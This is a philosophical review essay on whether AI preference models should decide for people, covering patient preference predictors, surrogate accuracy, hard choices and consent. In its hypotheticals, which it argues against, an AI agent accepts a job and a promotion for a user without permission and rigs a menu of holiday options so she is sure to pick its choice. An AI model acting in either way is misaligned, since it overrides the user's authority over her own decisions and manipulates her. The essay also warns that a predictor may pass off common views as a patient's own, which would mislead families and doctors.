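More recent work suggests that people sometimes delegate because they don't want to be the one who chose the outcome. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Nils Köbis, Zoe Rahwan and colleagues (2025) paid people more for reporting higher die rolls. About 95% were honest when they reported the rolls themselves, but only 12% to 16% were when they delegated the reporting to a machine by setting it a goal on a scale from maximum accuracy to maximum profit. Like Sen's guest, these people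 were happy to have something they were reluctant to take for themselves. However, they had chosen the machine's goal, so they were much more responsible for the result than the guest was for her host's generosity.

By contrast, some of the Claude users in Sharma and colleagues' study regretted sending messages they hadn't written themselves. Representative value should matter most for messages like an apology to a sister. The study can't show how many other users sent similar messages and were glad of the help, and no users were randomly assigned to write their own.

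### When choosing hurts

For *Tragic Choices* (2009), Simona Botti, Kristina Orfali and Sheena Iyengar interviewed American and French parents whose critically ill newborns had died after life support was withdrawn. In the United States, parents normally made the decision, while in France doctors normally made it unless the parents objected. The American parents expressed more guilt and more doubt about whether things could have gone differently. Many of the French parents thought the outcome had been inevitable.

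France and the United States differ in many other ways, and parents in the two countries may talk differently about grief. So the researchers also ran experiments in which people imagined being in the parents' place. Those who imagined making the decision themselves felt worse than those who imagined doctors making the same decision. Yet people were unwilling to give up the choice. Imagining a baby's death is very different from living through one, but the experiments' results were consistent with the interviews.

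In a 2004 paper, Botti and Iyengar had found a similar pattern with much smaller stakes. Some people in their experiment chose a yoghurt, and others received one that the experimenter had picked. The choosers were more satisfied than the others when the flavours were appealing, such as cocoa and mint, but less satisfied when they were unappealing, such as celery seed and chilli powder. Yet people expected to prefer choosing in both cases. This is a problem for experiments that measure the value of control by what people will pay for it, because people may pay for a choice that makes them less happy.

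Those people may not have been mistaken. A mother might believe she owes it to her child to make the decision herself, and accept that she will feel guilty afterwards. Her satisfaction would then be a poor measure of what she prefers, all things considered. The yoghurt eaters had no such duty, so they are more likely to have simply mispredicted how they would feel.

Research on choice overload is of limited relevance here because it varies how many options people have, and everybody still chooses for herself. Iyengar and Mark Lepper offered shoppers a display of either 24 jams or 6. Of the shoppers who stopped at the large display, 3% bought jam, compared with 30% at the small one. But a 2010 meta-analysis of 50 experiments found an average effect of almost zero. A later one, by Alexander Chernev and colleagues, found that large selections do cause overload under certain conditions, such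 as when people are unsure what they want. This research supports giving Ana a shorter list of flats, but not choosing a flat for her.

Sunstein argues in *Choosing Not to Choose* (2015) that forcing people to choose when they would rather not can be a form of paternalism. People have limited time and attention, and someone who asks a doctor or a friend to decide for her has exercised her freedom, so making her choose anyway would override her decision. He also discusses companies that could use people's past purchases to send them goods before they order them. This would probably suit someone who finds buying soap a chore, but someone who loves browsing in bookshops might object to receiving by post the same books she would have picked herself.

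### The chooser as one more feature

Defenders of preference models could reply that if people care who chose, a model can include that fact along with price, location and everything else they care about. Suppose Ana wants to book a holiday, and her AI agent has a perfect model of her preferences. It can always find the best holiday for her, which is worth 100. When she picks for herself, she sometimes overlooks a better one, so her holidays are worth 95 on average. But having chosen her own holiday is worth another 10 to her.

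| Who picks | Value of the holiday | Value of having chosen | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Ana | 95 on average | 10 | 105 on average |

An agent that considered only the holidays would book one for her and leave her 5 points worse off. An agent that also counted the value of choosing would leave the choice to her. If her own picks were worth only 85 on average, the 10 points from choosing would bring her total to 95, and the agent should book the holiday. The value of choosing can also be negative. If deciding about life support would be worth −30 to a parent, she might do better to let the doctors decide, even if her decision would be slightly better than theirs.

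This calculation is consistent with the evidential view. The value of 10 depends on Ana choosing her own holiday, but she can prefer to choose her holidays before she has chosen one, just as she can prefer the seaside. When she tells the agent to leave the booking to her, she gives it evidence of that preference. Bartling and colleagues measured such preferences from people's decisions, much as an economist measures how much someone likes wine.

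The agent would find it hard to learn that value from Ana's past bookings. If she made them all herself, having chosen added 10 to every holiday she considered, including the ones she rejected. Under the logistic rule, only differences in utility affect the predicted choice, so the 10 cancels out:

(uA + 10) − (uB + 10) = uA − uB

A model could therefore predict every holiday she would choose even if it left out the fact that she cares who chooses. To learn that she cares, the agent needs to know what she does when she can delegate the choice, and what she would give up to keep it. The agent couldn't learn this from Ana's groceries and flats if she had picked them all herself.

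The calculation also leaves open what the 10 is for. The agent could show Ana one excellent holiday and two dreadful ones, so that she is sure to pick the best. If she values the feeling of having chosen, she gets the best holiday and the feeling, worth 110 in total. In the choice-blindness experiments, people defended faces they had never chosen, so the agent might not even need to offer her a real choice. But if she values actually making the choice, a trick would give her only the 100, however pleased she felt. The experiments on control don't distinguish these possibilities, because the people who stayed in control also knew that they were in control.

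A more serious objection is that adding features to options can make a theory of preference too easy to defend. If "the best chair, which she took" and "the best chair, which the host gave her" count as different options, then perhaps "wine on Tuesday" and "wine on Wednesday" do too, and no set of choices would be inconsistent. Economists need independent evidence that a person cares about a feature before adding it. There is such evidence that people care who chooses. Sen also describes someone who won't take the last mango from a basket but would be pleased if somebody pressed it on her, and people in the experiments gave up real money to stay in control.

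The holiday example also assumes that each holiday has a value to Ana regardless of who picks it. That is reasonable, since she has had many holidays and knows roughly how she trades sunshine against cost. She may have no such ranking for the job. Sen's other reason for studying the act of choice is that people may have to choose before they have finished judging the options, as Ana will on Friday if she is still undecided. A model could then correctly include her wish to make the decision herself, but it would have no figures like the 100 for the agent's pick and the 95 for her own. Someone who holds the constitutive view can therefore accept the calculation for holidays but reject it for the job.

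## Predicting the choices of patients who cannot choose

Some patients can neither make a decision themselves nor hand it over to someone else, as Ana can with the job. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) begins with S, a 26-year-old woman whose heart stopped at home. Six months later, she is in a persistent vegetative state and depends on artificial feeding. She left no instructions, and her husband and parents strongly disagree about whether she would want the feeding to continue.

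In many countries, whoever decides for S should follow a standard called substituted judgment. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* divides this standard into two parts. One is the factual question of what S would have decided in these circumstances if she had been able to. The other is the moral claim that her doctors should do whatever she would have decided. An algorithm might answer the factual question better than her husband can, but that wouldn't establish the moral claim.

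### How well relatives guess

Nobody can ask an unconscious patient whether a relative's answer is right. Researchers therefore ask people who can still decide for themselves what they would want in imagined situations, and separately ask their relatives to predict what they said. In one scenario, the patient has been in a coma for months after a stroke and is unlikely to wake, and the question is whether doctors should try to revive her if her heart stops.

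Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, summarise their 2006 systematic review. It covered 16 studies, with 151 scenarios and 19,526 predictions by 2,595 surrogates, the people who would decide for the patients. The surrogates predicted the patients' choices correctly about 68% of the time. Surrogates chosen by the patients were no more accurate than next of kin, and several studies found that doctors were less accurate.

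The review also found that surrogates who had discussed treatment with the patient were no more accurate, but some individual studies found otherwise. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* lists a 1994 study that linked earlier discussions to better predictions, and a 1997 study in which surrogates did better after hearing the patient talk about her values. Perhaps the content of the conversation matters, since a couple can talk about dying without mentioning feeding tubes.

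A surrogate's score also depends on how much patients agree. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, 200 pairs of patients and surrogates considered treatments for a stroke. When the choice was between a clot-dissolving drug and no treatment, surrogates predicted 96% of the answers correctly. But 195 of the patients wanted the drug, so someone who always answered "yes" would have scored 97.5%. Surrogates identified only one of the five patients who refused it. Knowing patients personally should help most when they differ from the majority, but surrogates can score highly overall without noticing those differences.

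### From data to a recommendation

Shalowitz and colleagues also tested a rule that used no information about the individual patient. It predicted that she would want life-saving treatment if she had at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards, and would refuse it otherwise. Many scenarios gave no percentages, so the researchers treated a chance described as "unlikely" as below the threshold. Where they could compare the rule with surrogates, the rule was right in 78.5% of cases and surrogates in 78.4%. They suspect both did better than 68% because these scenarios were easier.

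*Use of a patient preference predictor to help make medical decisions* (Rid and Wendler, 2014) proposed a more detailed version that would work in five steps.

1. Researchers survey a large sample of the public about the treatments they would want in various situations. They also record characteristics such as age, education and religion.
2. They fit a statistical model that relates these characteristics to people's answers.
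3. When a patient can no longer decide, her doctor enters her characteristics and medical condition.
4. The model estimates how likely she is to want the treatment. It might report, for example, that 80% of people like S would refuse further tube feeding.
5. Her doctors and family consider this estimate along with what they know about her.

The personalised predictor that Earp and colleagues propose would rely on the patient's own words. With her permission, or failing that her family's, developers would collect material such as emails, blog posts, medical records and answers to questions about her values. They would then train an existing language model further on this material (fine-tuning) so that its answers reflect it. Developers could give her medical questionnaires more influence than her shopping history by training the model on the questionnaires for longer. Her family or doctors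 would describe her condition to the model and ask what she would want.

If S had often written that she would want any chance of staying alive, this system might predict that she would continue treatment even if most women like her would stop. Earp and colleagues also want it to estimate how certain she would be and how much say she would want her family to have.

### What researchers have tested

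The personalised predictor is still a proposal. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues reported in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (April 2026) that they had not yet completed or formally tested a detailed prototype. Rid and Wendler's predictor also doesn't appear to exist on the scale they envisaged.

Researchers have tested simpler systems. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) describes predictors built from an existing survey of people over 50. In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (2025), Sim, Quek and colleagues had people train an AI agent to make decisions about resuscitation for them. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues tested GPT-4 on synthetic patients, whose answers they had generated from the choices of real people with a history of cancer.

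| Test | Sample | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* | 1,811 Swiss survey participants | Predict whether each would want resuscitation if their heart stopped | Up to 70.6% correct |
| Sim and colleagues | 15 people | Decide about resuscitation in five scenarios | 86.7% agreement |
| Cheng and colleagues | 50 synthetic patients | Predict 20 treatment choices for each, given 28 others | 70.5% correct |

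The Swiss study compared a model using only demographic data with one using information likely to be in medical records and one using more information about the person's own preferences. All three predicted people's answers better than their partners did. How impressive an accuracy of 70.6% is depends on how evenly people were split. If 65% wanted resuscitation, always predicting "yes" would have been almost as accurate. Two of the developers, Georg Starke and Ralf Jox, had earlier criticised the personalised predictor.

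Sim and colleagues report a higher figure, 86.7%, but it comes from four workshops meant to explore what people want from such an agent. With 15 people and five scenarios, there were only 75 decisions, about 65 of them matched, which is too few for a reliable comparison with relatives.

*Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?* describes a test of GPT-4 on 605 synthetic kidney patients, each with fixed weights for considerations such as how long they would wait for a transplant. Because these patients have stable preferences by design, a model that predicts their choices well could still fail with real patients who have not settled how much a longer wait matters to them.

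None of these tests compared a prediction with what an unconscious patient wanted. Earp and colleagues explain why such a comparison may be impossible. The patient can't confirm the prediction at the time, and if she dies she never will. If she recovers, the illness may have changed her, so her answer may differ from the one she would have given before. They suggest comparing predictions from older data with what people say shortly before they lose capacity.

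### Whose reasons count?

The philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin objects that respecting a patient takes more than an accurate prediction from other people's answers. If 90% of people like Ana's neighbour vote for one party, nobody should fill in the neighbour's ballot on that basis. Stephen John defends a stricter view, that decisions for a patient should rest only on reasons and evidence that she did take into account or would have.

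In *Should Aggregate Patient Preference Data Be Used to Make Decisions*, Sharadin adds that developers must decide which characteristics to include and how to weigh them. Two reasonable teams might disagree about whether to include religion, for example, and their models could then give opposite answers about S, who would have endorsed neither team's decision.

But a ballot can be left blank, whereas doctors have to either feed S or stop feeding her. If they know nothing about her wishes, ignoring the statistics won't bring them closer to her own reasons. Earp and colleagues cite a 2022 argument by Jardas, Wasserman and Wendler that predictors help most when there is no other way to find out what a patient wants, for instance because she has no relatives. This is a strong argument for using group data as a last resort, but a weaker one for overruling a husband who remembers what his wife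 said.

Earp and colleagues reply that their system would use evidence about S herself, and that critics hold algorithms to a higher standard than they do relatives. If S had told her husband last month that she would never want a feeding tube, doctors would take his report seriously even if he didn't know her reasons. A language model might also produce the evidence for its prediction. In their example, the evidence is a 1990 email in which a man wrote that he would never want to be kept alive if he couldn't communicate.

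The email also illustrates an objection in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, whose title uses Earp's abbreviation for the personalised predictor. If S left a clear statement, her family need only find it, which a search tool could do. If she left nothing relevant, training a model on her holiday posts won't help. The predictor would be most useful if she left dozens of remarks about independence, hospitals and her grandmother's last months, none of them decisive. A model might combine these better than an exhausted husband could, but a test of the personalised system would have to show that.

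Starke and Jox also warn that when S's writings contain little relevant information, the model may present views that were common in its original training data as hers. Her family would then be relying on group statistics without knowing it. Earp and colleagues regard this as a technical problem that better fine-tuning might solve.

### Patients who object to being predicted

S might not want anyone to work out from her emails whether she should live. The philosopher Jakob Mainz argues that many people have strong preferences about how others predict their preferences, so a predictor could identify the right treatment and still go against a patient's wishes.

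People also care about who decides. Rid, Wesley and colleagues (2014), in *Patients' priorities for treatment decision making during periods of incapacity*, found that patients had three main goals: receiving the treatment they would prefer, sparing their family the burden and involving their family in the decision. No single goal was the main priority for a clear majority.

Jardas and colleagues distinguish two reasons for leaving the decision to relatives. The first is that relatives have a right to decide regardless of what the patient wants. Recognizing such a right would radically change practice in many countries. The second is that the patient wants relatives involved, in which case they can still make the decision with a predictor's help. According to figures Earp and colleagues attribute to the same paper, only 21.8% of patients still gave priority to family involvement after learning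 that surrogates often don't know patients' preferences. But a predictor that overruled those patients' families would be wrong about what the patients cared about most.

Earp and colleagues answer Mainz by making the system voluntary and letting people exclude sources such as social media. That works for people who decide in advance, but the system is mainly for patients who left no instructions, and most of them will not have said whether they want a predictor either. If S is such a patient, her family could consent for her, or developers could use only what she had published, go ahead without consent, or refuse to go ahead. Earp and colleagues take no position in their 2024 paper on which of these is right. The system could predict whether S would have consented, but if she objected to having her preferences inferred from her emails, that prediction would be another such inference.

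### What a predictor replaces

Daus (2025), in *Personalized patient preference predictors, being-towards-death and human autonomy*, disputes the claim that a predictor would respect autonomy better just because it was more accurate than surrogates. An accurate prediction of what a patient would choose would not be an exercise of her autonomy, because she would not have decided anything. But the same is true of her husband's guess, even a correct one.

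S can't deliberate, form an intention or commit herself to a reason, so the philosophical arguments that people can't decide by reading a prediction of what they will choose give no reason to prefer her husband's guess to a model's. Using the model would replace his guess without affecting her ability to choose. If the model is more accurate and she had no objection to it, it is hard to say what she loses.

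But her husband may lose something if he feels he owes it to her to make the decision himself. Or he may be relieved not to have to, as Botti and colleagues' interviews with bereaved parents suggest.

The case would be different if S had formally named her husband to decide for her. She may have trusted him to use his own judgement, without expecting him to reproduce hers. If doctors overruled him because a model was better at predicting her treatment preferences, they would be overriding a choice she had actually made, which was to let him decide.

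### When the patient is awake

Suppose Ana breaks her wrist and has to choose between surgery and a cast. A personalised predictor gives a 95% chance that she will choose surgery. Her surgeon should still ask her, partly because 5% of such predictions will be wrong, but also because the surgeon may not operate if she chooses the cast, however out of character that choice seems. Using the prediction to authorise surgery would replace her own decision, whereas S had no decision to replace.

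A predictor could still help Ana decide. The National University of Singapore's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)* describes a system under development as a "patient co-pilot". Its developers want it to learn how a person's priorities shift between situations, show which values support each recommendation and point out where they conflict. Ana could reject a recommendation if she saw that it gave too little weight to playing the piano again.

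Angela Ballantyne and Rochelle Style suggest using a predictor to draft instructions for future care, which a person could correct and approve while she still has capacity. If S had approved such a draft, her family would have had her own choice as well as a prediction. But the draft might also have influenced her, as biased writing assistants influenced even people who accepted none of their suggestions. It might be safer to ask a person for her own answers before showing her any predictions.

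### Questions the patient never considered

At 26, S may never have thought about tube feeding. Even people who answer a researcher's question about it may be forming a preference on the spot, which limits how accurately anyone can predict their answers. In Abdel Haq and colleagues' study of life stories, people repeated 74% of their choices. If answers about treatment are equally unstable, each person could have a steady leaning but give an answer that matches it only 85% of the time. Two answers from the same person would then agree with probability 0.85² + 0.15², or about 74%. Even a predictor that knew everyone's leaning would match only 85% of their answers, so the surrogates' 68% accuracy may be less poor than it looks.

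According to *Patient preference predictors revisited*, the developers of increasingly personalised systems assume that more detailed data will bring them closer to patients' true preferences. That assumption is plausible if S often said that a life without ever talking to anyone again would be worthless to her. Her values would then imply an answer about tube feeding, even though she had never drawn that conclusion.

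Suppose a patient who can no longer choose wanted every chance of staying alive and also dreaded being a burden. Her decision about continuing treatment might have depended on how she came to weigh the two, or on whether her doctor or her mother raised the subject first. If a model uses her emails to estimate a 60% chance that she would have continued, this could mean either that she had a preference and the model is unsure what it was, or that she had none and would have decided to continue in 60% of the ways her deliberation might have gone. More emails might raise or lower the figure in the first case, but in the second they could at most make it more precise.

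On the constitutive view, the second case may be common among people who have never faced the question. S's doctors could still follow the more likely outcome, but they shouldn't describe it as what she wanted. *AI preference prediction beyond substituted judgement* (Weissglass, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proposes using predictions to judge a patient's best interests instead. Doctors would then ask which treatment would be best for S, and could take her values into account without claiming that she had already settled the matter.

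## Whether a perfect preference model could decide for someone

Unlike S, Ana can still choose for herself. It is Thursday evening, her reply about the job is due tomorrow, and she hasn't made up her mind. Suppose her preference model is now perfect and captures every fact about what she prefers. The argument for letting it send the reply has three premises.

1. Before Ana decides, there is a fact about which option she prefers.
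2. The model knows that fact.
3. What matters about her decision is that she gets the option she prefers.
4. So Ana loses nothing that matters if the model decides for her.

Several of the positions described earlier reject one of these premises.

| Premise | Who rejects it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Ana already prefers one option | Buchanan | Her preferences come into being as she chooses |
| | Slovic | People often build a preference only when they face the question |
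| The model knows which option she prefers | Armstrong and Mindermann | Opposite wants can explain the same behaviour |
| All that matters is that she gets it | Scanlon | Choosing can express a person's own taste and thought |
| | Korsgaard | A person becomes the author of her actions by choosing on principle |

Calling the model perfect assumes away Armstrong and Mindermann's problem. Someone who holds the evidential view accepts that Ana already has a preference, as does a behaviourist who counts possible choices. But neither view implies that only the outcome matters, because a theory of what preferences are doesn't cover what is valuable about deciding. Someone who accepts all three premises must also believe that choosing is just a way of getting things.

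A defender of the argument could say that Ana's preferences include making the choice herself, as in the holiday example. But then following a perfect model would sometimes mean leaving the decision to her, so the argument would no longer support deciding for her whenever the model predicts which job she prefers.

### What Ana would choose

Even if Ana has no ranking tonight, there may be a fact about what she would choose tomorrow. A defender of replacement could rely on that fact instead, and claim that what matters is getting what she would choose. This argument doesn't require preferences to exist before choices.

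But if query theory is right, Ana's choice may depend on whether her mother or her new manager rings first. The model may correctly predict that she would stay in the first case and accept in the second, but neither prediction is more truly "what she would choose". It could predict who will actually ring first and choose accordingly, which would let the timing of the calls decide her job. Timing could sway her own choice too, but she could notice its influence and ring her sister before replying.

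Suppose Ana would accept no matter who rang. The model would still only be predicting her choice, and for some purposes a prediction isn't enough. Her neighbour may know that she would promise to feed his cat in August if he asked, but if he never asks and she goes on holiday, she hasn't broken a promise. Likewise, a prediction that she would consent isn't consent, which is why her surgeon had to ask her about her wrist.

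Dworkin, in *The Original Position*, makes this point against the philosopher John Rawls, who defended principles of justice by arguing that people would agree to them if they didn't know their own talents and tastes. Dworkin writes that a hypothetical contract "is no contract at all". He imagines that on Monday he doesn't know the value of a painting he owns and would sell it for $100. On Tuesday he learns that it is valuable. It would be unfair for a court to make him sell it for $100 on Wednesday just because he would have accepted that price on Monday.

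A hypothetical agreement can still draw attention to good reasons. In another of Dworkin's examples, two people playing poker discover that a card is missing. The one with the winning hand refuses to abandon the round, though he would certainly have agreed to this solution if someone had suggested it before the game. That hypothetical agreement doesn't commit him to anything, but it helps show that abandoning the round is fair. Similarly, the fact that Ana would take the job may suggest that she has good reasons to take it, which she can consider herself.

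### Who has the last say

Dworkin makes an exception for a man who is unconscious and bleeding. If the man would have consented to a transfusion, his will already favored it, so he loses nothing by the doctor being unable to ask him. If Ana is still undecided, her will may not favor either option, and anyone can ask her.

In *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, Enoch (2017) tries to explain why hypothetical consent matters only in some cases. He compares two unconscious patients who would both refuse a transfusion. One is a Christian Scientist who rejects it on religious grounds. The other is afraid of needles but doesn't identify with his fear. Enoch thinks doctors may treat the second patient, but that treating the first is at least more troubling, because it violates a commitment central to who she is.

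Someone might object that a patient's hypothetical consent adds nothing to the case for treating her. If she would have agreed to a transfusion because she wants to live, her wish to live is already a reason to treat her. Enoch replies that she might have agreed out of fear of death, a sense of duty to her family or a desire to finish a philosophy paper. Her doctor needn't know which, so the fact that she would have agreed may explain better than any of these motives why the treatment is permissible.

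Enoch then separates two concerns behind asking for consent. Nonalienation is the concern that a person's life should fit her deepest commitments, and sovereignty is the concern that some decisions are hers to make. He imagines his daughter refusing to pass him the salt because she worries about his health. His deep commitments aren't at stake, but once he has insisted, the decision about his own dinner should be his, even if he would have decided differently in other circumstances. He concludes that hypothetical consent can sometimes satisfy the concern for nonalienation, but never the concern for sovereignty.

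Nonalienation gives the model little guidance about the job, because Ana cares deeply about both her work and her sister, and either life would fit her commitments. Sovereignty gives the model a reason not to send the reply at all, even if the evidential view is right and the model has correctly identified her preference. Sovereignty is therefore a strong objection to the third premise.

In a later article, Enoch argues that an autonomous life is better for being autonomous, other things being equal, and that a person lives more autonomously the more control she has over her life. A defender of replacement might disagree, but Ana gives up control by letting the model decide for her even if it always does what she would have done, just as a passenger isn't steering even if the driver always turns where she would have turned.

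### If the past already fixes her choice

According to determinism, the past and the laws of nature together fix everything that happens. If determinism is true, someone with enough information could have known on Monday that Ana would accept on Friday. Her deliberation could still be the reason she accepted.

Determinism therefore doesn't establish the first premise. It implies that there is a fact on Thursday about what Ana will do, but she may do it by forming a preference she doesn't yet have. If the model replies for her on Thursday, she will never make Friday's decision, so we have to ask what she would have done. Determinism gives that question a definite answer only if we specify the details of the imagined Friday, including who rings first.

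Perhaps nobody has the last say in a deterministic world, in which case Ana lacks it whether or not the model intervenes. Even then, a reply that results from her weighing the reasons would differ in an ordinary way from one the model sent without her.

To predict Ana perfectly, the model might have to simulate her in such detail that the simulation itself deliberates. The simulation may then have made a choice, but that choice would be more like an identical twin's than Ana's own. If a twin who thought exactly as Ana does promised to start work in September, the promise would not bind Ana.

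### A machine that returns hard choices

Ruth Chang argues that AI systems should leave some choices to people because people can commit to one of two options that are on a par. In the New Statesman (2021), she wrote that developers had so far treated aligning AI with human values as a problem of uncertainty about what those values are. In her view, some questions about a person's values have no answer until the person commits to one.

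In *Human in the Loop!*, Chang distinguishes machines that aid a decision from machines that make it. A careers app might tell Ana how often people like her succeed in each kind of job, and leave the choice to her. Chang doubts that anyone could confine AI to aiding decisions, since banks have used algorithms for years to decide who qualifies for a mortgage. She proposes that machines which make decisions should identify options that are on a par and prompt people to choose between them. She thinks it is acceptable for a machine to pick at random if it is merely uncertain, can't compare the options or is applying a vague concept, but not if the options are on a par.

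Oxford Faculty of Law's *The Parity Model* describes a one-year project in which Chang and her colleagues are developing such systems, using simplified models. A recruitment system would flag a hard choice between candidates, and the hiring committee would say which values mattered most. The committee's answer would settle that choice and help shape how the algorithm handled later ones. The team is also building a prototype app that takes people through the values at stake in their hard choices and invites them to commit.

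Under this design, Ana's model could order her groceries but would return the decision about the job to her. Chang says machines can also predict how people would commit, but that human and machine values will become misaligned unless people actually commit (summarised in Cheng, 2025, *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium*).

Suppose the model predicts that Ana would commit to interesting work. It accepts the job for her and then treats her work as more important than her weekends with her sister. Ana never made that commitment, so she is dismayed when the model also accepts a promotion that takes up her Saturdays. An imperfect model could easily make this mistake, but a perfect one would factor in that she hadn't committed and predict her reaction correctly. So the misalignment Chang predicts isn't inevitable, but even a perfect model can't make the commitment for her.

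In Cherwell's *Ruth Chang*, an interview from 2026, Chang compares a perfect preference model that decides for someone to well-meaning parents who choose their child's career, partner and city. Their choices may be good, but someone who followed all of them would become the person her parents wanted. The comparison is persuasive if the model arranges most of a person's life, but weaker if it makes a single decision, since someone who let her parents choose her first job could still make most of her other choices herself.

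The system would also have to interpret Ana's answer correctly. If she clicks "accept" because it is late and she is tired, she may only be drifting, but her click looks the same as one made with commitment. Even a real commitment may not last. The system would therefore need to ask whether she is committed to her choice, and ask again from time to time.

### Recognising a hard choice

Goodman (2021), in *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence*, argues that parity limits what AI can decide. Machine learning requires an objective function, which scores a system's performance as a single number, and single numbers can't represent parity. For algorithms meant to be fair, he argues that if two definitions of fairness are on a par, only people can commit to one, which engineers can then build into a system. This limits systems that reduce everything to one score, but a system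 could keep several scores and compare them.

In *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, Wang (2025) explores a design of that kind and separates identifying a hard choice from resolving it. A system that adds up weighted goals can't identify one, because it always finds a winner or a tie. Another common method, Pareto optimisation, keeps every option that can't be improved in one respect without getting worse in another. Given a choice between preventing the Holocaust and eating a piece of cake, it would keep both options, though nobody would find that choice hard.

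Wang suggests giving a system several scoring functions with slightly different weights. If they all give the same option the highest score, the system can choose it, and if their top options differ, the choice is hard. Here is how two such functions might score Ana's options out of 10.

| Option | Interesting work | Closeness to family | Score if work counts for 45% | Score if work counts for 55% |
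|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staying | 5 | 8 | 6.65 | 6.35 |
| The new job | 9 | 4 | 6.25 | 6.75 |
| The new job, slightly improved | 9.2 | 4 | 6.34 | 6.86 |
| A similar job nearby | 9 | 7 | 7.90 | 8.10 |

Both functions rank the nearby job first, so the system could apply for it on Ana's behalf. They differ on whether the new job is better than staying, and the slight improvement doesn't remove that difference, just as adding whipped cream doesn't settle the choice between Chang's desserts.

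Wang hasn't tested this design. To use it, someone would have to decide that any weight from 45% to 55% is reasonable for Ana. The functions would also conflict in the same way if she had a settled weight that the designers didn't know. More data could help them find the weight only in that case, because otherwise Ana has no settled weight to find.

The writer Stephen Downes responds to Chang that deep learning systems already weigh many complex possibilities and learn people's actual values from examples. He may be right that a system could learn people's hesitations as well as their rankings. But a system can consider many possibilities and still give each a single score. Examples also show only what people have valued so far. If Ana doesn't settle how much her work matters until Friday, no earlier example will contain her answer.

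### Can a machine make the commitment?

In Wang's view, a person resolves a hard choice by forming a preference they didn't have before, through deliberation that changes them. Current AI agents can't revise their own goals as freely as people can, and Wang is unsure whether they should, because an agent that changes its goals might adopt harmful ones. Even an agent that could do this wouldn't solve Ana's problem. If it deliberated and came to rank interesting work above closeness to family, it would have settled only its own priorities.

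Laitinen and Sahlgren, in *Incommensurability, Incomparability, and Robotic Choices*, deny that robots can commit to anything, because they have no will and no personal authority. They also doubt that designers can make the commitment in advance, much as nobody can make a meeting's decision before the meeting. They point out that someone who builds a faulty voting machine has power over the result but isn't exercising the voters' power to elect.

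They also consider a simpler solution, treating both options as good enough and letting the robot toss a coin. That seems fine for a delivery robot choosing between two streets. Wang points out that a self-driving car that had to return every hard choice to its driver would be useless and sometimes dangerous. Chang's proposal therefore suits rare choices that leave time for an answer, like Ana's, better than choices a machine must make in a fraction of a second.

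### When Ana hands over the decision

So far the model has acted without Ana's permission, but she might tell it to decide for her. That would be an actual choice, so Dworkin's objection to hypothetical contracts wouldn't apply. Enoch suggests that a person who consents to an arbitrator's authority may give the arbitrator the power to create duties for her. If Ana freely hands over the decision, knowing what she is giving up, she is exercising her sovereignty, so the model doesn't violate it.

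A person might also have good reason to let the model decide. Danaher argues in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* that we should sometimes welcome the gaps in responsibility that autonomous machines create. For example, parents deciding about life support for their child might be grateful for such a gap.

Ana can let the model choose between the jobs without forming a preference herself. If she already prefers one, the model can act on that preference. If she doesn't, it can only forecast her choice or pick for her, and she still hasn't committed herself to the work or to staying near her sister. The model also needs her actual permission. If it sent the reply because it predicted that she would say "You decide," it would again be relying on hypothetical consent.

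Ana could avoid some of these problems by committing to a standing rule, such as putting family first whenever two options are close, which the model would then only apply. This works well when new cases resemble the ones she had in mind. But Laitinen and Sahlgren argue that such a commitment can create new hard choices. Even if Ana's rule favours staying over the present offer, a better offer might be on a par with staying, and the rule wouldn't settle that choice. She may also need to interpret the rule. The higher salary could pay for her sister's childcare, so it isn't obvious which option puts family first. The model could predict how she would interpret the rule, but she would not yet have interpreted it herself.

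Ana's endorsement afterwards could make the new life more fully her own from then on, but it can't make the original decision hers. The law sometimes lets a person ratify a contract that someone else made in her name without authority, but ratification is a separate act, and she can refuse it. If Ana can still turn down the job after the model accepts it, she is making the decision herself, only later. If she can't, her later approval doesn't show that the model was entitled to decide. People often come to like what they have, and Bob would approve of having become a conspiracy theorist. Enoch makes a similar point about a Christian Scientist who is perfectly happy about her transfusion afterwards. He thinks treating her was still more troubling than treating the patient who was afraid of needles.

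### Groceries, a career and a vote

Ana has bought the same coffee and oats for years. She very probably prefers them to the other brands, the model predicts this correctly, and she mainly wants to find them in the cupboard. All three premises are close enough to the truth. If she asks the model to replace whatever runs out, she might miss a cheese she would have noticed in the shop, or the pleasure of browsing if she enjoys it, but she can get both back by going to the shop.

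She may have no preference about the job for the model to act on. If it accepts for her, she may end up with interesting work and a good salary without having settled how much they matter compared with living near her sister. She may also be unable to tell when to give the job up, like anyone who adopts a plan only because the model recommended it. Even if she already had a preference, she would lose the final say over where she lives and works. The model could help and still leave the decision to her, for instance by finding flats in both cities or pointing out that she hasn't asked her sister what she thinks.

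Suppose the models could predict every ballot in a national election. The government could cancel the vote, save the expense and install the predicted winner, and the same candidate would take office. Many voters settle on a candidate months in advance, so the first two premises may be true of them. Yet Enoch argues that a government whose policies fit everyone's deep commitments is still a dictatorship if the people it governs have no say. People give the winner authority to govern by voting, so without a vote they wouldn't have given it to anyone, even if the forecast correctly identified whom they would have chosen. They would also have to trust whoever ran the models, because there would be no ballots to count.
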